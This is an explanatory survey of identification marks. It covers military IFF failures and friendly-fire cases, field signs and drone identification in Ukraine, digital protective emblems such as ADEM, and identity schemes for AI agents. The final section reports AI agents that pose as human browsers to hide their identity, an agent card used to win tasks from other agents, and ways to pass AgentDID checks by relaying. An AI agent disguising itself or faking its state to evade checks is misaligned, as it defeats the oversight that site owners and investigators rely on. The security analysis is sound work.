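The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply. Ground staff had found the encrypted Mode 4 working before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches at the proper times, but some power failures did not trigger a cockpit warning. A British missile unit that routinely checked departing aircraft had not reported a fault, yet there was no firm evidence that the Tornado had responded to any IFF interrogation during the mission. The air force had a procedure for aircraft with failed IFF, but the crew could not follow it unless they knew theirs had failed.

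The battery could send Mode 4 questions but not Mode 1 questions, because nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes that all coalition aircraft were using. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it had to reach its headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery, which may have made the codes harder to get. The inquiry concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely. But if the power failure disabled the Tornado's whole transponder, the aircraft would not have answered a Mode 1 question either. Two checks that each fail 4 per cent of the time will both fail only about once in 600 attempts if their failures are independent, but a shared power supply can disable both at once.

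The inquiry placed much of the blame on factors other than the IFF set. The army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado because of its flight path. With a better view of the surrounding airspace, the crew might also have recognised the aircraft as friendly without a working IFF.

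The head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended a live challenge and response with every aircraft after take-off, and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. Both measures make it more likely that someone will discover that a transponder isn't replying before a missile crew does, though they don't make the transponder itself more reliable.

### The Red Sea, 2024

On 22 December 2024, the US cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at two American F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*. One missile hit its target after both crew members had ejected. The other passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet, whose crew had nearly ejected too. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the cruiser also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

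Hours earlier, the carrier's group had made its first attack on Houthi forces in Yemen, and the Houthis had responded with drones and anti-ship missiles. The cruiser's crew mistook the first jet for one of those missiles. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the Navy's investigation, which found that the ship's IFF had failed repeatedly. Old data stayed on the screens, Mode 5 information did not appear, and IFF data did not match up with the radar tracks the ships shared. The people on watch did not know the system was not working.

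The Tornado's fault was in the aircraft, but here the fault was in the ship that had to read the mark. A crew that doesn't know about such a fault may think a friendly jet is sending no signal, even if its transponder is working perfectly. This makes the wartime practice of treating an aircraft that approaches a carrier as hostile until it proves otherwise particularly dangerous, because the jet may be identifying itself to a ship that cannot display the signal.

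Other safeguards were also weak. Link 16, a radio network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been cutting out. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and a radar plane overhead had equipment problems. Calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored.

The investigators still held the captain responsible, concluding that the decision to fire was "neither responsible nor prudent" given all the information available to him. In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy stressed poor joint training, a lack of cohesion in the carrier group, and the failure of people on the cruiser to speak up forcefully enough. The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the 45 days before the incident with the group. The technical and human explanations are compatible, since a crew that knew the carrier's routine might have suspected that its own screens were wrong.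 But retraining one crew would not have been enough, because the Navy found that the IFF software problem affected other ships too. By December 2025 it had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the wider combat system.

### Losses in the war with Iran, 2026

Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on the morning of 2 March 2026, during Iranian attacks with aircraft, missiles and drones. In *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), US Central Command attributed the losses to mistaken fire by Kuwaiti air defences. All six crew members survived.

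People at first assumed that a ground-based missile battery had shot down the three F-15Es. But *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (Rogoway, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, based on three people familiar with early accounts, that a single Kuwaiti fighter had launched three missiles. Rogoway could not confirm this but finds it plausible, given the damage to one of the jets and the fact that everyone survived. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* notes that CENTCOM had not publicly confirmed the account.

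The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, still lists the three aircraft as destroyed by friendly fire but does not explain why it happened. It is therefore well established that friendly forces shot the jets down, but not that IFF failed. The Kuwaitis may never have sent an IFF query, or they may have received no reply or misread one.

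An American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. According to CENTCOM's preliminary finding, the pilot ejected because another US aircraft had targeted the jet by mistake (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). It was unclear whether anything had hit the jet. Abraham (2026), in *Iran war*, reports that an unnamed US official told the Associated Press that American forces had fired on it, and that the Pentagon is replacing the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting".

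### Coloured tape and painted letters in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine brought back field signs like those used at Marston Moor. Both armies began the war in 2022 with many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles, and from a distance a soldier in green camouflage could belong to either side. Ukrainian soldiers wrapped yellow tape around their arms and later switched to blue, reportedly to stop Russian infiltrators from passing as Ukrainians. Some have worn green. Russian troops often wore white armbands and later red tape. They had also worn white armbands in Chechnya in the 1990s, when their opponents had similar equipment too.

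Tape has the same strengths and weaknesses as the old field signs, including the risk to friendly soldiers who have not yet heard that the colours have changed. Bright tape also makes camouflage less effective. An enemy drone operator can use it to find soldiers and, if he knows the current colours, to confirm which side they are on.

The Russian vehicles that crossed into Ukraine in February 2022 had large white letters painted on them, most often Z, V or O, which outside observers generally took to indicate different groups of forces. The Z soon lost much of its value as a military sign because supporters of the war in Russia put it on private cars, clothes and buildings. During their counter-offensive near Kharkiv that September, Ukrainian crews painted white crosses on their vehicles.

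### Small drones

A soldier who hears a small drone usually cannot tell whose it is. Both sides have flown large numbers of the same Chinese-made commercial models, so recognising the type does not help, and the drone is often too small for him to see any tape or paint on it. Many soldiers treat every drone as hostile. Losing a friendly drone costs a few hundred or a few thousand dollars, while sparing a hostile one may get several people killed, so by the earlier arithmetic, firing at an unknown drone can make sense even if it is probably friendly.

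Jamming causes similar losses. A jammer blocks every drone that uses the frequency it covers, and soldiers on both sides have complained of losing drones to their own jammers. It is much less clear how often armed drones hit their own side's troops. Videos that supposedly show this usually come from the opposing side, and they rarely show who was flying the drone or what the pilot thought he was attacking. Neither army publishes figures, so any estimate would be a guess.

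Developers in both countries have announced identification devices for small drones, but there is little public evidence about how many units use them or how well they work in combat. Manufacturers sell Mode 5 transponders for larger unmanned aircraft that weigh a few hundred grams, which is still heavy for a small drone that also has to carry a battery and an explosive. The transponder could easily cost more than the drone, and it would help only soldiers with an interrogator, which most infantry do not have. The plain identity broadcasts that some countries require of civilian drones are cheaper, but on a battlefield they would reveal the drone's position to the enemy.

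Capture is a more serious problem for small drones than for fighter jets. An air force may lose a few transponders in a year, but armies in Ukraine lose thousands of drones, many of which come down on the enemy's side of the line. If they all held the same key, the enemy could recover it within days. Giving each drone its own key would limit the damage, but every unit that might shoot at drones would then need an up-to-date list of valid keys. Until that is practical, units can tell their neighbours when and where they will fly, as American commanders began to do for helicopters after the Black Hawks were shot down.

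## Protective emblems that machines can read, 1977 to 2026

A red cross on a hospital roof helps only if the attacker can see it. By the 1970s, the ICRC had concluded that a visual emblem alone could no longer give effective protection (D'Cunha and Vignati, *IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem*, 2026). Additional Protocol I of 1977 therefore added "distinctive signals", which medical units and transports may use alongside the painted emblem. One is a flashing blue light that identifies medical aircraft at night, when nobody can see the cross on the fuselage (Swissinfo, *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace*). An annex to the Protocol sets the light's technical details and also provides for radio signals and identification by radar.

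These signals make a medical aircraft recognisable from further away, but they are no harder to fake than a painted emblem. Anyone can fit a blue lamp, so the law relies on banning misuse here too. The signals are also meant for a person who will notice them and know what they mean. A missile that finds its own target will not react to a blue light unless someone has programmed it to.

### An emblem for autonomous weapons

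*A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024) proposed an emblem that such weapons could detect. Most of the team work at the German armed forces' university in Hamburg, and the German defence ministry funded the research.

One weapon they describe is the SMArt 155, an artillery shell that searches the ground within about 150 metres and attacks without a human operator's approval. It examines an object's shape, material and temperature, and attacks if two of the three match a target. Armies often use the same armoured vehicle to carry troops and to carry the wounded. An ambulance of this kind would probably match all three, and a red cross on its side would not change any of them.

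The proposal relies on sensors that many missiles, drones and guided shells already carry, such as daylight and thermal cameras, radar and satellite navigation. It has an active part, in which the protected site transmits a signal, and a passive part, in which the weapon has to recognise protected people and places by itself. For a hospital or another fixed site, the active part would work like this:

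1. The hospital constantly transmits a radar signal containing its position and a secure code.
2. The weapon receives the signal and asks a database whether a protected site is on record at that position and whether the code is genuine.
3. The weapon sends a radio query to an electronic tag at the hospital.
4. If the tag replies, the weapon breaks off the attack.

Hinck and colleagues estimate that this exchange could begin up to 30 seconds before a missile arrives. A missile flying at 250 metres per second would then be 7.5 kilometres away. But the tags have a range of a few metres to several kilometres, depending on their type and any obstructions. If the tag answers only from 500 metres, the missile has two seconds to receive the reply and turn away. If the weapon cannot reach the database, the proposal falls back on a human operator, but jamming that cuts off the database could easily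 cut off the operator as well.

Ambulances and medics move, so a database of positions does not help them, and a medic on foot cannot carry a radar transmitter. Hinck and colleagues discuss putting a radio tag on every weapon in the world and treating anyone without a tag as protected. Like the distinctive sign, the tag would mark fighters instead of the people the law protects, and autonomous weapons would classify a fighter who pried the tag off his rifle as protected. Every arms manufacturer would have to cooperate, and every existing handheld weapon would have to be refitted, so it is hard to imagine states adopting the scheme.

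For the passive part, software would search the weapon's camera images for the ordinary red cross and for people whom the law protects without any emblem, such as wounded or surrendering soldiers. Hinck and colleagues would write some rules from the Geneva Conventions into the software and train it on a large collection of daylight and thermal images, including combat videos from the internet and scenes from video games and films. The software would use pose estimation, which infers what people are doing from their posture. A field hospital could also arrange its containers in a cross of fixed dimensions, which a cruise missile could recognise when it compares the ground below with its stored map.

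Soldiers could learn to exploit such software, for example by faking a posture that it classifies as a sign of injury. Hinck and colleagues suggest training the software against a second program that produces misleading images, which should make it harder to fool. They also warn that an enemy might insert altered images into the training data so that the software fails to detect real emblems.

The proposal authenticates the transmitted signals with certificates like those that identify websites. Such a certificate takes up one to two kilobytes, while a passive radio tag holds about one, so engineers would have to shrink the certificate. Hinck and colleagues considered a blockchain, a shared record that no single body runs, but preferred a neutral central authority such as the ICRC. That authority could revoke an emblem after misuse, or even every emblem that the offending party uses. Revoking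 them all is dangerous because a weapon that checked only for valid certificates would no longer avoid a real hospital, which keeps its legal protection whatever its government has done.

A false emblem would also be more useful than it is now, because it would turn the weapon away automatically, while a painted cross may only make a gunner hesitate. Even if a human operator had to confirm each case, the delay would give the target time to shoot the weapon down. The incentive to cheat therefore grows with the reliability of the system, and only strong authentication can offset it.

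Hinck and colleagues' proposal is a concept, with no reported prototype, field trial or figures on how often software would recognise an emblem or a wounded soldier. It would work only if states fitted their weapons with the right receivers and did not program them to ignore the signal.

### How the digital emblem works

An emblem painted on a hospital's roof does not mark its servers. The ICRC has described a case in which malware spreads automatically through the computers that manage an enemy's military supplies and also reaches a hospital's computers. The laws of war already forbid deleting patient data or interfering with medical equipment, but the attackers may not know whose computers they have reached. The ICRC's Digital Emblem Project is meant to let them identify a hospital's computers.

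The most developed design is ADEM, short for Authentic Digital Emblem, which comes from the technical university ETH Zurich. *ADEM* (2023), the paper that presented it at a security conference, set three security requirements. An attacker must be able to confirm that an emblem is authentic (authentication) and to do so without revealing a possible attack (covert inspection), and the parties behind an emblem must be answerable for it (accountability). Linker (2026), in *ADEM Core Specification*, sets out the design in detail. It works in five steps:

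1. **Authorisation.** An authority, such as a state or a humanitarian organisation, signs an endorsement. This is a certificate for the public key of, say, a hospital group, and it also states that the group may issue emblems. The authority can restrict the endorsement to certain domain names or network addresses and set a maximum lifetime for the emblems.
2. **Commitment to a key.** The hospital group links its main key to its own web address by means of a certificate in a public log. It cannot later deny that the key was its own.
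3. **Issue.** The hospital group signs the emblem, a short statement listing the names or addresses of the protected servers, with a start and an expiry date. An example in the specification is valid for about 31 days.
4. **Publication.** The hospital group places the emblem and the endorsements in the domain name system (DNS), the public directory that computers use to turn a name such as example.org into a network address. Linker specifies the format in a companion document.
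5. **Checking.** An attacker who is considering a server looks up its name in the directory and fetches whatever emblem is there. The attacker's software tests the signature and dates, then whether the key belongs to the organisation that the emblem names, and finally whether an outside authority has endorsed that organisation for this server.

Linker defines eight possible results for the check, ranging from an emblem with no signature to one endorsed by an authority the attacker trusts. Each attacker decides which authorities to trust. An army may reject an endorsement from the enemy's health ministry but accept one from a neutral state or the ICRC, and a hospital can publish several endorsements.

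If a ministry endorses a hospital group for all names ending in hospital.example, with a maximum emblem lifetime of 30 days, the group can sign a valid 20-day emblem for records.hospital.example. An emblem for a server at army.example, or one that lasts a year, falls outside the endorsement and fails the final test. The same limits apply to a thief who steals the group's key.

ADEM does not use challenge and response. Anyone can copy the emblem from the directory, just as anyone can copy a painted cross, but the copy is of little use because it still lists the hospital's servers, not the copyist's. Software posing as the Red Cross could not produce a trusted endorsement for its own server.

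### A military server behind a hospital's name

The signature ties the emblem to a name or an address, but an attacker cares about the machine behind it. In *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (2025), Liskij, Ding and colleagues point out that whoever runs the network controls which machine that is. An army could assign the hospital's protected address to a military server, or pass the server's traffic through a genuine hospital computer so that everything seems to come from the hospital. The signature would be authentic in both cases. The second method is similar to the relay, since a real bearer's emblem is used to protect another machine.

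Liskij and colleagues designed a stricter emblem to prevent this. A neutral organisation such as the ICRC installs a small program and a key in a sealed area of the hospital computer's processor, which the operating system cannot read or alter. To check for the emblem, an attacker must first break into the computer and leave a program there that opens an ordinary encrypted connection to the attacker's server. The sealed program adds a signed token to every such connection, whoever is at the other end. The server uses the token to check whether the sealed program and the attacker's program are on the same machine. If they are, the attacker has found a protected computer and not another machine hiding behind a protected one.

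The design is backed by more formal proof than most marks in this field. Liskij and colleagues used Tamarin, a program for verifying security protocols, to prove that an unprotected machine cannot pass the check. They also proved mathematically that nobody can distinguish the attacker's messages from those of a normal website, and that the token reveals almost nothing else about the hospital's computer. In their prototype, producing a token added about 144 milliseconds to each connection.

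The first proof assumes the sealed area stays sealed, and researchers have extracted keys from such areas before. The scheme also does not work on rented cloud machines, which many hospitals use. Above all, it helps only attackers skilled enough to break in unnoticed. Liskij and colleagues consider that level of skill realistic for states, and suggest that other attackers rely on ADEM for a preliminary check. A hospital could use both, though it may be uneasy about a safeguard that takes effect only once a hostile program is running on its computers.

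### Four requirements for emblems in war

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body that writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a group on digital emblems in 2025. The group's requirements of July 2026, set out in *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026), cover the red cross and many other possible uses, including diplomatic pouches, press vehicles, shipments of hazardous waste and protected wetlands. The safeguards needed vary by use, and emblems under the laws of war have to meet four demands.

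These emblems must be verifiable. The people who check them intend to attack whatever is not protected, so they will heed an emblem only if they are confident that their targets cannot fake it.

The check must also be undetectable. If a server's owner could see who was looking for an emblem, every look-up would warn of a possible attack, and armies would stop looking. D'Cunha and Vignati compare this with the painted cross, which does not reveal to its bearer when someone is watching it through binoculars.

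An attacker who looks up a name in the public directory is partly hidden, because the request often passes through shared servers that also handle other people's requests. The attacker is better hidden when more people make the same request. If researchers and automated scanners look up a hospital's emblem 1,000 times a day, an attacker's request will hardly stand out, but if only attackers look it up, one request is enough to reveal an attacker. Fainchtein and colleagues allow designs in which some parties could detect a check, for example if the attacker is hidden among enough other requesters, but they require each design to specify who could detect it and under what conditions.

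The third demand is that emblems be removable. Easy removal was a weakness in field signs, as when Fairfax took his off at Marston Moor and passed for a Royalist. A hospital that removes the emblem from its servers gains no such advantage, because they then look like any other civilian servers. The hospital keeps its legal protection but no longer has a way to show it.

Hospitals need this option because an emblem can attract attackers as well as deter them. Suppose a hospital faces a 6 per cent annual chance of attack by armed forces that would spare it if they recognised it, and a 4 per cent chance of attack by people who would not. If an emblem prevents all attacks of the first kind but doubles the risk of the second by making the hospital easier to find, the total risk falls from 10 to 8 per cent. If the first risk is only 3 per cent, the total rises from 7 to 8 per cent. Whether an emblem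 reduces the risk may change from month to month, so the group leaves the decision to each issuer.

Removal here requires that nobody can find out afterwards that a particular server ever had an emblem, so letting the emblem expire is not enough. This is difficult with signed statements, since anyone who saved a copy can still show that the hospital issued it. Under ADEM, the public log would also still show that an organisation had prepared a key for issuing emblems, though not which servers it marked.

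Finally, authorisation must be decentralised. States and other competent parties authorise their own medical services, and no central body controls who uses the emblem. The ICRC regards this as continuing existing practice, in which the authority responsible for a hospital decides for itself when and where to display the red cross. Hinck and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for their own emblem. A central authority would be simpler for a weapon to consult and could revoke emblems quickly. But it could also refuse an emblem to one side's hospitals, and a thief who stole its key could undermine every emblem at once. Decentralisation avoids these risks but makes the attacker's judgement harder, since the attacker may have to decide whether to believe a signature from the enemy's government.

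### Secret checks and proof of guilt

Checking for an emblem in secret makes it harder to hold an attacker responsible. If attackers wipe a hospital's patient records, a prosecutor will want to show that they knew the server was protected. The hospital cannot show this if it could not detect the check.

Fainchtein and colleagues distinguish three levels of proof. The lowest establishes that anyone could have found and verified the emblem at the time of the attack. The middle level adds that the attacker fetched the emblem, and the highest adds that the attacker verified it. A hospital could prove either of the higher levels itself only if it detected the attacker's check, so the check could not be secret. The attacker could keep a record of the check, but a guilty attacker is unlikely to hand it over.

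Diplomatic pouches do not raise this problem, because a customs officer has no reason to hide that he checked one. He can sign a record of the time, place and result that both governments can use later.

In war, prosecutors will probably have only the lowest level of proof, but it is still useful. Armed forces must check whether a target bears an emblem, so if the emblem was there to find, the attackers either saw it or failed to look. That may not be enough for a crime that requires intent. Even this level of proof conflicts with the need to remove emblems, because a record that the emblem was in place on a given day also shows that the server once had one. The hospital might keep the record private until it needs it in court.

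An honest attacker has a similar difficulty. A commander who checked for an emblem, found none and hit a hospital by mistake would like to prove that he checked. Liskij and colleagues describe this as an open problem. A failed check, like a silent transponder, does not prove that the target had no emblem, because somebody may have tampered with the emblem on its way to the attacker.

### Honest use and the risk of attack

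A valid emblem gives an attacker information but does not block anything. Swissinfo quotes Stéphane Duguin, who heads a Geneva foundation that helps humanitarian organisations defend themselves against cyberattacks. He calls the emblem a good way to reduce the risk of targeted attacks in conflicts, but stresses that organisations need other defences too.

He describes two threats to these organisations. Criminals extort ransoms from anyone they can, and states attack organisations whose work or beneficiaries they oppose. The emblem seems unlikely to help much against either. A criminal gang, unlike an army, has no wounded of its own for an enemy to spare. A state that targets a humanitarian organisation already knows whose servers it is attacking. In 2022 intruders reached ICRC servers holding the personal data of more than 515,000 people, and in May 2026 an attack on the UN's World Food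 Programme exposed data on about 600,000 households in Gaza. The emblem is better suited to the attacker in the ICRC's example, who does not want to harm a hospital but may do so by accident.

Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, told Swissinfo that when states adopted the red cross in 1864, some people might also have feared that it would attract attacks, but marked ambulances became targets less often. This is some reason for optimism about armies, but it is weaker evidence about the internet, where an attacker can search for marked servers from another continent and may never be identified.

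The signature shows that an authority endorsed a hospital and that the hospital marked this server, but not how the server is used. Even the sealed processor area proves only which machine is answering. ADEM's rules restrict emblems to services that are unambiguously protected, but no part of the check looks for military files on the server. An army could store its maps on a real hospital server with a valid emblem, much as German soldiers fired from a marked ambulance.

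Misuse of a signed emblem is easier to trace than misuse of a painted cross. A signed emblem on a military server is evidence against whoever signed it, and attackers can stop trusting an authority that keeps endorsing organisations that misuse the emblem. But someone has to discover the military use first, and the person most likely to do so is an intruder from the other side, whom few people will believe.

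### Testing, standards and treaty law

On 9 July 2026 the ICRC launched the second phase of the project at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and presented a prototype it had developed with ETH Zurich. The Order of Malta's *Global Launch of the Digital Emblem Project, Phase II* (2026) lists among the partners the Swiss and Saudi governments, Microsoft, the British and Australian Red Cross societies, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology. Several national Red Cross societies have tried the prototype. Swissinfo gives no results from these trials and reports that testing and refinement will take several more years. Nobody yet knows what the emblem will cost, and some organisations may lack the money or staff to use it.

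Technical standards are also at an early stage. The charter in the IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)* requires the group to produce three documents in strict order: the requirements, an overall architecture, and a protocol for finding and checking emblems through the domain name system. Its timetable set the final call for comments on the requirements for November 2025, but they were still a draft in July 2026. The initial work covers only things with a domain name, which excludes many hospital machines. ITU-T's *LS on initiation of two new work items on digital emblem* (2026) announced two technical reports, one on emblems under the laws of war and one on industrial equipment that its owners have wrongly left exposed to the internet.

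Governments have supported the idea but have not committed to using it. In October 2024 the conference of the Red Cross movement and the 196 states party to the Geneva Conventions encouraged the ICRC to continue consulting on a digital emblem. A few weeks later the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a coalition of large technology companies, pledged to promote the emblem's adoption. The ICRC's *The Digital Emblem* (2026) reports that on 2 November a major internet conference in Wuzhen, China, selected the project as one of its outstanding cases.

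The laws of war do not yet define the digital emblem. Gisel told Swissinfo that adding a definition would allow the specific rules on the red cross to apply fully to the digital version, including states' duty to suppress abuses such as marking military servers with it. States could add the definition by amending the annex that defines the blue light, or by negotiating a fourth additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which would take longer.

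## Declared names and signed credentials for AI agents, 2023 to 2026

A digital emblem marks a server that stays in one place, whereas AI agents visit other people's servers. Most agents either identify themselves by a name they declare or don't identify themselves at all.

When a program requests a web page, it includes a short text called the user-agent string that names the software. Browsers send one, as do crawlers, which are programs that read large numbers of pages automatically. Google's crawler uses the name Googlebot, OpenAI's uses GPTBot and Anthropic's uses ClaudeBot. Senders write their own strings, so anyone can use any of these names.

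Many site owners still rely on declared names. A file called robots.txt lists which pages each named crawler may read, but compliance is voluntary. Owners who want to appear in Google's search results often give Googlebot more freedom than other crawlers, so operators of other crawlers have a reason to use its name.

### How often crawlers use false names

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) estimated how often requests use a false crawler name, based on 40 days of visits to 36 websites at one institution. Nearly all requests under a well-known crawler's name come from one network. Google's network, for example, sent 99.62 per cent of the requests under Googlebot's name. The researchers therefore treated requests from any other network as probably false. They found that 33 of 9,103 requests under Googlebot's name were suspicious, or 0.4 per cent. For Baiduspider, the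 crawler of the Chinese search engine Baidu, the figure was 381 of 15,132, or 2.5 per cent.

The test can mistake a genuine crawler for a false one, because a company may use a second network. It can also miss an impostor that rents a server on the right network. More than 90 per cent of ClaudeBot's requests, for example, came from Amazon's cloud, which is open to any paying customer. The institution had already filtered out some impostors, so the true rate of impersonation was probably higher.

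Companies that sell protection against bots benefit if the problem looks large, but their figures are similar to the academic ones. DataDome's *The AI Traffic Report* (2026) found that nearly 2.4 per cent of requests under the name PerplexityBot were false in February 2026. HUMAN Security put the rate at 5.7 per cent for 16 AI crawler names over two weeks.

A small share of false requests can still do harm. PPC Land's *Scanners posing as ClaudeBot hunt credential files from 824 addresses* describes impostors who used Anthropic's name while searching websites for files that could give them access. DataDome sent requests under false agent names to about 700,000 of the most visited websites, and most granted full access. Many of those pages are probably open to any visitor, so the test is stronger evidence that few sites check names than that a false name gains access.

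### Agents that pass as people

An agent can also leave out its name, much as Fairfax took the paper out of his hat. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agent products, found that six used names like those of the Chrome browser and connected from home or local internet addresses. For 21 of the 30, the developers had not documented whether the agent discloses by default that it is an AI. In a test for DataDome's *The Great Masquerade*, researchers asked xAI's chatbot Grok to fetch a page from a website they had set up. The site received 16 requests from 12 addresses, and no request mentioned Grok or xAI. Amazon is suing Perplexity over agents that allegedly posed as human users in this way.

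Developers could reply that an agent running an errand for one person is more like that person's browser than like a crawler. But they also have an incentive to hide their agents' identity. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which carries more than 16 per cent of internet traffic, began to block AI crawlers by default, according to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026). For websites that joined from 15 September 2026, it planned to also block agents on pages with advertising, unless the owner chose otherwise. An agent that gives its real name may then be worse off, just as a guerrilla is for wearing a distinctive sign, because it can be turned away from a page it could have read by posing as Chrome.

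### What an agent identifier would identify

Some researchers want agents to carry much more than a name. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed agent identifiers, live monitoring and activity logs so that regulators and others could learn where, why, how and by whom agents are used. For example, if an agent causing harm has started other agents to do parts of its task, stopping the harm may require finding all of them.

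*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes that such an identifier refer to an instance, roughly one user's chat session with one AI system. The model's name is too broad, because an attacker may have hijacked one session and not the others. A user account is also too broad, because it covers all of that user's sessions. The paper compares the identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which distinguishes one particular Boeing 747 from others and can be used to look up its maintenance history.

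The identifier would come with other information, such as:

- earlier incidents that involved the instance, its user or the whole system;
- safety certificates and test results;
- the instructions the instance is working under;
- the instances that created it, and those it has created.

If an agent ran an influence campaign by starting a separate instance for each target, an investigator could use the last item to trace every instance to one source.

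Chan and colleagues expect demand for identifiers mainly where agents can do a lot of damage, such as when they make payments or contact people. A bank might want to know an agent's record before it accepts an instruction, and an investigator might need to know whom to ask about an incident. Services could encourage adoption by limiting how often unidentified agents can make requests, or by letting identified ones skip CAPTCHAs. They propose limited experiments, and services would still admit agents without an identifier.

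An attacker could alter an identifier on its way to the recipient, invent one in somebody else's name, or attach a genuine one to another agent. Encryption and signatures deal with the first two attacks. Preventing the third requires tying the identifier to each of the agent's outputs. Even then, the recipient has to trust whoever wrote the information.

The two papers also identify risks to privacy and security, and a risk of concentrating power. An agent's instructions may contain private details about its user. Chan and colleagues suggest showing each party only the information it needs, and perhaps revealing the user's identity only to government authorities. They concede that anyone who receives such information can pass it on.

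### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth is a more modest proposal. It replaces the typed name with a signature that identifies the operator, meaning the company or person who runs the agent. Chowdhury (2026), in *terms.txt*, builds on it in a design for controlling access to websites. In that design, a request works like this:

1. The operator creates a pair of keys and publishes the public key at a standard address on its own website, say bot.example.
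2. The agent asks another site for a page. It includes the address bot.example in the request and signs the request with the private key.
3. The site fetches the public key from bot.example, or uses a copy it saved earlier, and tests the signature.
4. The site checks that the signature has not expired and that it has not seen the same request before. It then decides what the agent may do.

The agent picks the random number itself, whereas in challenge and response the site sends one. The site therefore has to store the numbers it has seen, but not for long, because signatures in Chowdhury's design last at most five minutes. An early version of the software accepted both of two identical requests if they arrived while the site was fetching the key. Chowdhury fixed this by making the site record the number before it fetches anything.

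The signature also covers the name of the site and the page. This prevents a simple form of relay, in which a dishonest site receives a signed request and passes it on to another site as its own. The whole exchange added only 0.20 to 0.65 milliseconds to each request.

In Web Bot Auth, operators vouch for themselves. If the key is on OpenAI's website, a site owner who knows of OpenAI has good reason to think the request came from OpenAI's systems. A key on bot.example shows only that whoever controls that address published the sender's key.

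The draft standard does not cover what an agent may do or on whose behalf it acts. Chowdhury's design adds a signed statement of purpose, but the signature does not guarantee that the statement is true. Suppose a company declares that it is requesting a page to answer one user's question, then uses the page to train a model. The site could not have prevented this, but it would have signed evidence of the company's promise and could refuse the company's later requests if it learned of the breach.

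### Agent cards and workload certificates

Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google developed, lets AI agents find out what other agents can do. An agent's operator publishes an agent card, a file that gives the agent's name and skills and explains how to connect to it. The operator can sign the card so that others can detect changes. But Otsuka and colleagues point out that agent cards are self-declared. Nobody else confirms which model the agent uses or whether it has the listed skills, so a hostile operator can publish whatever it likes. The security company Trustwave found that a malicious agent could use its card to win most of the tasks that other agents hand out, without faking its identity.

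Workload certificates come from the organisation that runs the computers. SPIFFE is a widely used standard for them. Before issuing a certificate, software on each machine checks details of the program requesting it, including the account it runs under and the package it came from, against a register. The certificate expires quickly, so a stolen copy soon stops working. Otsuka and colleagues consider this the most mature way to authenticate agents and report that the payments company Block uses it in production.

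The certificate identifies a running program but not the model or the instructions inside it. It also works best within one organisation, because an outsider has no particular reason to trust a company's internal register.

### AgentDID, a decentralised identity system

A decentralised identifier is an identifier that its owner creates from a key pair without going through a central registry. A public record, often a blockchain, stores the matching public keys. Other parties can then sign credentials about the owner, for example about the tools an agent can use.

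In *AgentDID*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind for agents. The agent's controller registers an identifier, and the agent asks an issuer for credentials. To confirm which model the agent uses, the issuer sends it a prompt and checks the reply for that model's watermark, a hidden statistical pattern. The issuer also tries the agent's tools and records the agent's scores on standard tests.

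Another agent checks these credentials by challenge and response, and confirms that it trusts the issuer. It can then set a small task with a deadline, such as summarising a text, looking up the date and calculating a hash of the text. If the two agents have worked together before, they can also compare hashes of their conversation to check that both still have the same record of it.

Xu and colleagues assume that an attacker can control any number of agents and the network between them, but that controllers and issuers do their part of the identity setup honestly. Under these and some standard cryptographic assumptions, they offer a proof that an attacker has almost no chance of faking either an agent's identity or its current state.

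The argument about identity is fairly convincing, but the one about state is weaker. An agent that cannot do the small task could relay it to one that can and sign the answer with its own key. An agent could also save the conversation and calculate the correct hash without using the conversation in its work. Similarly, it could pass the watermark check by forwarding the issuer's prompt to the genuine model. Even an agent that passes honestly could switch to another model the next day.

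The experiments measured cost and speed but did not test resistance to attack. Registering an identifier took about 15 seconds on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain and would have cost about $0.88 on the real one. A full check took about 13.5 seconds, whether one pair of agents or 50 pairs did it at once. Nearly half of that time was spent on identity, mostly waiting for the blockchain, and most of the rest on the small task. A delay that long may be acceptable before a long job, but it is far too slow for fetching a web page.

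| Mark | Who vouches for it | What a successful check shows |
|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | Nobody | That the sender typed this name |
| Web Bot Auth | The operator | That the sender has a key published at this web address |
| Signed agent card | The operator | That nobody has altered the operator's own description |
| Workload certificate | The organisation running the computers | That a registered program is running |
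| AgentDID credentials | An issuer the checker trusts | That the sender has the agent's key, and that the issuer once accepted its claims |

### Standards and real use

Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards, regulations and guidelines in an April 2026 gap analysis and found only workload identity ready for production. One draft standard that combines several methods still had "TODO Security" in place of a discussion of security.

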